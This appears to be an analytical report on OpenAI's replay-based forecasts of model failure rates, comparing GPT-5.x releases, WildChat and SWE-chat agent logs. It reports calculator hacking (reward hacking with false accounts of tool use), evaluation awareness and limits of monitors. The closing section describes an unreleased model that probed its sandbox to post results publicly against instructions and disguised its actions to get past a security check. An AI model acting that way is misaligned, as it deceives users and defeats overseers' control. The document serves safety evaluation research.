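Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always far more common than others, and any forecast that ranks common failures above rare ones will correlate well. Per 100,000 replies in real use, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 322 times and mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation 2.2 times.

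GPT-5.2's failure rates predict GPT-5.4's almost exactly as well as the replay forecasts do. In the rounded figures published by Williams and colleagues, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories, with the multiplicative error in brackets.

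| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 (1.0) | 65.0 (3.2) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 (1.0) | 25.0 (1.6) |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 (1.6) | 17.9 (2.2) |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 (1.7) | 56.0 (1.1) |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 (2.5) | 267.7 (1.2) |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 (21) | 11.0 (3.2) |

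The nine largest errors among the 20 replay forecasts were all underestimates. In a safety forecast, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that replays would forecast failure rates better than the previous model's rates would. They scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were true. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The result depended on a few common failures. The replays' large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset their loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. Labeling errors may explain part of the loss on fabricated facts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspects that the software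 that removes personal details causes false positives in this category.

The replays beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasises this result because large changes matter most. But selecting categories by how much they changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, since it is wrong by at least 1.5 in all 11. The replays beat the no-change forecast in three of the nine categories that changed less, and a developer has to act before knowing which categories will change a lot.

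The replays predicted failure rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. Much of that advantage comes from categories with perfect or near-perfect scores on Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line fitted to earlier models predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

### Forecasts fixed in advance, then revised

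Williams and colleagues submitted their GPT-5.4 forecasts to a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then corrected two mistakes, one in the rates derived from Challenging Prompts and the other a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The copying error had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

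The table gives each version's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Version of the forecasts | Replays against GPT-5.2's rates | Replays against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

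The April forecasts are a fair test of the method because the researchers couldn't have adjusted them to fit the results. But when OpenAI decided whether to release GPT-5.4, it would have had the March forecasts instead, and those didn't clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues warn that even the 0.047 should not count as a confirmed result, since they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

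### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator, for example to work out 18% of 2,340, but behaves as though it had searched the web for the answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. A correct answer does little harm, but the user gets a false account of where it came from.

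Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misconduct that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period. They later ran their automated audit on conversations replayed with GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it covers one fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

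For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. In a sample of 200,000 replies, that would be about 70 cases instead of the predicted three. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to flaws in their copy of the product. They suspect the main flaw was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since changed this. Their explanation is plausible for a failure that depends on how the model uses a browser.

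An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misconduct. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred at most about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, with at most a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

OpenAI's tests of a different monitor, which checks its staff's coding sessions, give a reason for doubt. According to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed one kind of misconduct at a time from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind that nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half of them serious.

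### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it does with users. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to label whole conversations as real use or evaluation. They searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment evaluation, a test for deception, cheating or similar misconduct. They also searched it for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

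| | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

When labeling conventional tests, the model seems to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

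Replays closely match real conversations partly because a replay is a real conversation except for its last reply. The conventional tests in the comparison don't include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its own tests use real conversations and so don't have the problem of invented prompts. The results therefore support real prompts over invented ones more than they support replays over Challenging Prompts.

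The 26.8% in the table mostly reflects a single scenario, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. About 6,000 of the group's roughly 10,000 samples came from this scenario, and the model mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 44% of those 6,000. In 8 of the group's 15 scenarios, it never mentioned one in its reasoning.

Replays had lower rates than real use on all three measures. A reply under the forum post suggests this is because models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and the basic replays reproduce fewer such surprises. This is another way the replays differ from the real product, though a minor one here.

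These figures are for GPT-5.2, and later models may differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports very little metagaming in replays with GPT-5.6 Sol. But thezvi's November 2026 blog post, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Changed conversations or a flawed copy of the product

A forecast can be wrong because people have started to send different requests, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each category:

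- GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's old conversations, which is the forecast.
- GPT-5.4 replies, generated in the same copy of the product, to conversations that people later had with GPT-5.4.
- GPT-5.4's real replies to users.

Suppose the rates are 8, 10 and 30 per 100,000. The first two differ only in the conversations, so changed conversations account for a factor of 1.25. The last two have the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the flawed copy accounts for a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives the full error, a factor of 3.75. The two errors can also cancel. With rates of 20, 10 and 20, each error is a factor of two, but in opposite directions, so the forecast looks perfect.

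In the categories with the largest errors, the flawed copy of the product contributed much more to them than the change in conversations between the two releases. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. This is the best direct measurement available, and it counts against the simple claim that safety tests fail because use changes.

The measurement covers only a small change in use, though. The GPT-5.2 conversations were six weeks to three and a half months older than the GPT-5.4 conversations, and both sets came from the same consumer product. In OpenAI's Signals data, writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell by only about half a percentage point a month from 2024 to 2026. The study also excluded Codex, the API and business accounts, where much of the move to delegated tasks took place. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence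 that the method would stay accurate if a new model could suddenly do much more for its users.

OpenAI treats even a 1.5-fold change as large, so a factor of 2.5 is not negligible either. It also reflects more than changes in use, because each old conversation contains GPT-5.2's replies, which may affect how the new model responds even if people ask for the same things.

The weekly failure rates described earlier are weak evidence in the other direction. Because the rates swing within one release, Williams and colleagues infer that they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of a long period. But noise probably explains some of the variation, in addition to the updates to the models' standing instructions. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week, so a failure that occurs five times per 100,000 replies would turn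 up less than once a week.

I think the claim about changing use holds in a narrower form. For consumer chat over a few months, how a test chooses its prompts and how well it imitates the product seem to matter more than changes in what people ask. Nobody has measured this for a shift as large as the one from chat to agents.

### What the replays leave out

The ChatGPT replays cover only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They leave out Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, Enterprise accounts, the API and Codex. They also leave out conversations with attached files, because OpenAI's software couldn't yet process them. The sample therefore misses a person who uploads a contract and asks whether it is safe to sign, and a recruitment program that summarises CVs through the API.

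The method also can't find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. At ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, such a failure would occur about 90,000 times a week. Finding rarer failures before release still requires stress tests.

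### Replays in later system cards

OpenAI published replay estimates before it named the method. In the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards, it called them evaluations with representative prompts. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, it described the software as experimental, with "sometimes significant biases".

By July, OpenAI was presenting the results as forecasts in the GPT-5.6 card. It replayed past GPT-5.5 conversations using both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared their replies, so that flaws in its copy of the product would affect both models alike. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It saw no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in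 ten, and it did not correct for testing many categories, so a few of the significant changes may be luck.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations to check how closely the copy of the product matched the real one. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content, which is mostly consistent with noise, and 1.5 for misconduct, where several errors were too large to be noise.

The card omits the last step of the method, the check after release, because OpenAI had changed its software so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. The harassment figures suggest how much those changes affected the forecasts. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment rules in 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July, it forecast 8.6 for Sol, yet harassment was not among the significant changes from GPT-5.5. Most of the sixfold difference must come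 from the way OpenAI measured harassment. A forecast rate is meaningful only when compared with another rate from the same version of the software.

Later cards use the method less for ChatGPT. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September, includes a section on replaying coding sessions of OpenAI's own staff, but none on forecasting failure rates in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that on more than 54,000 of those coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. The GPT-5.6 card had a forecast of forbidden content in its chapter on model safety. The same chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, lists Challenging Prompts but no such forecast.

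The graders may also become less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can infer the model's behaviour from its reasoning, is lower than Sol's. If a model stops writing in its chain of thought that a claim is false, the graders will miss some of its lies. They would miss these lies in both the replays and real use, so the two rates could still agree and the check after release wouldn't reveal the problem.

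## 2026: where old chat logs stop predicting

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations to replay. In June 2026 two of its researchers, Sheahan and Carroll, tried replaying WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. This is the most direct test so far of how a safety test performs when its prompts stay the same but use changes. Forecasts from the old conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. The WildChat forecasts were much worse for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, though the experiment can't show that the age of the prompts was the reason.

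### Old conversations, new models

Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, deleted the last reply in each and had five OpenAI models write replacements: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the new replies for 19 kinds of failure. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

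The figure of 2.44 comes from an experiment in Williams and colleagues' paper on replays. Some forecasts were much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies could be forecast at anywhere from about 1 to 110. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled.

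Forecasts based on WildChat were modestly useful for choosing between models. For a given kind of failure, they correctly identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

Forecasts can rank the models correctly even when the rates are wrong, because some errors affect every model alike. If WildChat's many sexual requests tripled the forecast rate of sexual content for every model, the models' order would stay the same. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each kind of failure, the WildChat ranking correlated at 0.57 with the ranking in real use. Across all the rates, they report correlations of 0.65 for WildChat and 0.91 for replays of recent conversations, but the large differences between common and rare failures inflate both figures.

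WildChat also revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking, in which the model misuses its browser tool to do sums, appeared in its replies to WildChat conversations about as often as in real use. Old prompts can therefore expose a new fault if ordinary requests trigger it.

### Why the paper and the blog post differ

The two publications describe the same experiment but give different numbers. For misconduct other than harmful content, such as lying about tools, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.5, while Sheahan and Carroll report 3.6. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they analysed additional models. Their post adds o3 and GPT-5 to the three models in the paper, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The lists of failures also differ by a few entries.

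According to the post, WildChat's errors are also 1.86 times those of replays from private data, but the paper's figures of 2.44 and 1.75 give a ratio of only 1.4. The 1.86 appears to use replays of each model's own conversations as its baseline, which no developer has before release. The paper's figures are better to cite because their baseline is a forecast that a developer could have made.

OpenAI's graders read the model's chain of thought, which outside researchers can't do. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The paper's difference was not statistically significant. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as expected, because this failure is a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its answer.

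A public set of prompts also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models in the same order.

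This is weak evidence that ordinary chats can predict rare, serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may only measure general quality. Scores on both also tended to change in the same direction over time, which by itself would make the rankings similar. They also worry that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

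### The failures tied to agent work

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of the 19 failures as most closely connected with agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other 13.

The factor of 37 can't be an ordinary average on the same scale as the others. The six belong to a group of eight kinds of misconduct whose average error was 3.6. No multiplicative error can be below 1, so the six can average at most about 4.5 and can't be 37 times worse than any other group. A few extreme misses may have produced the larger figure, since a raw ratio becomes enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. Sheahan and Carroll don't explain the calculation, but they also used a measure that allows for chance in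 small counts, and the six did significantly worse on that too. It is reasonable to believe that forecasts based on WildChat are poor for these failures, but not that a typical forecast is off by a factor of 37.

Part of the error may come from OpenAI's copy of the product. For GPT-5.4, replays of recent conversations also failed badly on one of the six, calculator hacking, but came within a factor of about 2.5 on the other five, so a flawed copy probably doesn't explain all of the error. Old chats contain few requests that lead a model to search, run something and report back, so they give it few chances to misreport that kind of work.

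The real rates in this comparison come from ChatGPT, which Johnston and colleagues found uses outside tools much less often than Codex. The experiment shows that WildChat poorly predicts tool use in a mostly conversational product. WildChat would probably give even worse forecasts for a coding agent, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Why the result does not isolate age

WildChat differs from the traffic it had to predict in several ways at once:

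| | WildChat | ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2023 to May 2024 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| People | Anonymous visitors to a site for AI developers | Users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models |
| Earlier replies in each conversation | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Recent models |
| Requests that need tools | Very few | Many |

Any of these could explain the larger error. An anonymous site, for example, would probably have attracted more requests for explicit stories in 2026 as well.

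In the chat experiment, all these differences together raised the average error from 1.75 to 2.44. Unless some of them cancelled each other out, age alone added less than 0.69.

The post also covers two older models, o3 and GPT-5. If both publications report simple averages over nearly the same failures, the error for these two must have been about 5, twice that of the three newer models. Yet their real traffic should be closest in time to WildChat, so they would have been the easiest to forecast if only the age of the logs mattered. This is weak evidence against age as the only cause, because the five models are much closer in date to each other than to WildChat, and other features of o3 and GPT-5 could explain their larger error.

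OpenAI could run a cleaner experiment by replaying ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2026 through the same model, which would hold the company and product line constant. Outside researchers could split the larger release of WildChat into early and late conversations from the same site, after removing the apparently automated ones. Neither experiment would fully separate the effect of a conversation's age from the effect of tool use, because people began to ask for tool use only when products offered it.

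Williams and colleagues also caution that, because WildChat came from OpenAI's models, it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's later models better than that of other companies' models.

### What a replay of agent work needs

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but to replay the repair of the payment tests, a tester needs the repository as it was that afternoon, the test database and the payment company's server. If the new model runs a command that the old agent never ran, the transcript contains no result for that command.

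Connecting the new model to the real systems would defeat the purpose of the test. As Williams and colleagues point out, an unreleased model could leak data or damage something while being tested for those risks.

They used a tool simulator instead. When the new model issues a command, a second model writes the result that the command would probably have produced. The simulator has four sources of help:

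- **The original session.** If the new model runs the same command as the old one, it gets the same result. This also reproduces errors that can set off misbehaviour, such as a service that was briefly down.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy of the repository and return the real output, as long as they don't need a network or anything else outside the copy.
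- **A database of past commands and their results** from other sessions, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so the simulator can look something up but can't change it.

The test covered about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 replayed it, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. Without the additional help, the simulated ending passed as real in 11.6% of cases. With all four sources, it passed in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

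The 49.5% figure depends on how good the judge was. The researchers alternated between improving the judge's instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass by luck. But the same model played both roles, so the judge might overlook mistakes that the model tends to make. A human programmer who knew the repository could be harder to fool.

A convincing session also doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. To test accuracy, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions and compared the rates of misconduct with the original ones. According to OpenAI, the rates matched "just about, within error bars". The replays predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper gives no rates from staff's later use of GPT-5.5 to check this against.

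The sessions were a random sample, but only from those for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Work that depends mainly on email, a shared calendar or a customer database would be harder to reconstruct. Williams and colleagues also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a serious limitation because a much more capable model is the most likely to take a different path.

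### Public records of agent sessions

Outside researchers would need an equivalent of WildChat for agents. The largest candidate is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), first released in April. By September it held almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls.

The sessions come from open-source developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io and published the logs with their code. Each log is linked to the code the developer finally saved, known as a commit, so Baumann and colleagues can tell which lines the agent wrote and which of these the developer kept.

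The sessions look very different from the benchmarks that developers use to compare coding agents. A typical benchmark gives the agent a well-defined problem and checks whether its solution works:

| | Typical coding benchmark | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Complete from the start | Often refined over several messages |
| Task | Write a change to the code | Most often, among specific requests, explain existing code (18.2% of prompts) |
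| After the first attempt | The test ends | Users object to or correct the result after about 46% of prompts |
| Measure of success | Tests pass | 59.4% of the lines the agent wrote end up in the commit |

The agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users had to notice most misunderstandings themselves. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. These commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and the two groups of commits may contain different kinds of software, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole fourfold gap. A test that only checks whether the program works could miss these weaknesses.

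SWE-chat also provides a rare outside check on company figures. In its data, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, and one turn in 1,000 lasts 55 minutes or longer. For the same measures, Anthropic reported 45 seconds and just over 45 minutes. The figures are fairly close, given how different the two groups of users are.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) combines an early version of SWE-chat with logs that developers had left in public repositories through another tool, SpecStory. The 20,574 sessions contain 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misunderstood the request in 27% and misreported its own work in 23% (an episode could have several labels). Objections became less common over time, but broken instructions and false reports made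 up a growing share of them. A test set with the proportions of an early month would give these two problems too little weight.

In about 90% of the episodes, developers lost time or trust but suffered no irreversible damage. The severity labels are less reliable than the rest, since the model's labels matched the human experts' in only 64% of a sample of 100. The study also includes only problems that someone complained about, so it misses false reports that developers didn't notice.

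SWE-chat probably misses some of the worst sessions for a similar reason. If someone abandons the agent's work without committing anything, the log never becomes public. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions ended this way and deserved a score of zero, the average success score would be 58.6 out of 100 instead of 73.2. The dataset also contains no private company code, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

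The collection itself changes quickly. In April, 44.3% of the lines of code the agents wrote survived into commits, and by September 59.4% did. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Researchers have already turned these sessions into new benchmarks. *SWE-Together* (2026) uses SWE-chat and several smaller donated collections to test agents in conversations with a simulated user, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) also builds on SWE-chat. Both benchmarks are based on real requests, which is an advantage over invented tasks, but their fixed tasks will still become outdated as the way people use agents changes.

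SWE-chat could also support replays, since it contains the original tool results and links to the code, two of the four things OpenAI's tool simulator relied on. An outsider would still lack the private services an agent used and some of the files the developer never committed. It is also unclear how well the results would match real traffic. Williams and colleagues checked WildChat against ChatGPT and say that public data on agents would need its own check, which only a company with private agent logs could do.

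### A model that kept trying

Even current requests may not reveal what a more persistent model will do with them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described an unreleased model that could work on one task for very long periods. The model had gone through OpenAI's usual tests, which were designed for models that work on shorter tasks. When a limited number of staff then used it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways those tests hadn't captured.

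In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to a public website. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, and then posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

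The model's response to a blocked path had changed, but the request was not new, so an outdated mix of use can't explain this failure. A replay would have included the right request, but a tool simulator would also have needed to reproduce a weakness in the sandbox that nobody knew about. A simulator that only returned "access denied" would have made the model look safe.

In another case, a security check blocked the model as it tried to obtain other participants' private solutions. The model disguised what it was doing and continued. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

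OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to keep following its instructions over long tasks, because the model had followed them less well there than over short ones. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to check. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests went along with safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

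Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines, and other reviewers might have rated that as more severe.

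By the time of the report, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. Both results come from the company's own monitoring of a small group of users. The replayed situations were also the ones that had prompted the safeguards, so they are weak evidence about faults that have not yet occurred.
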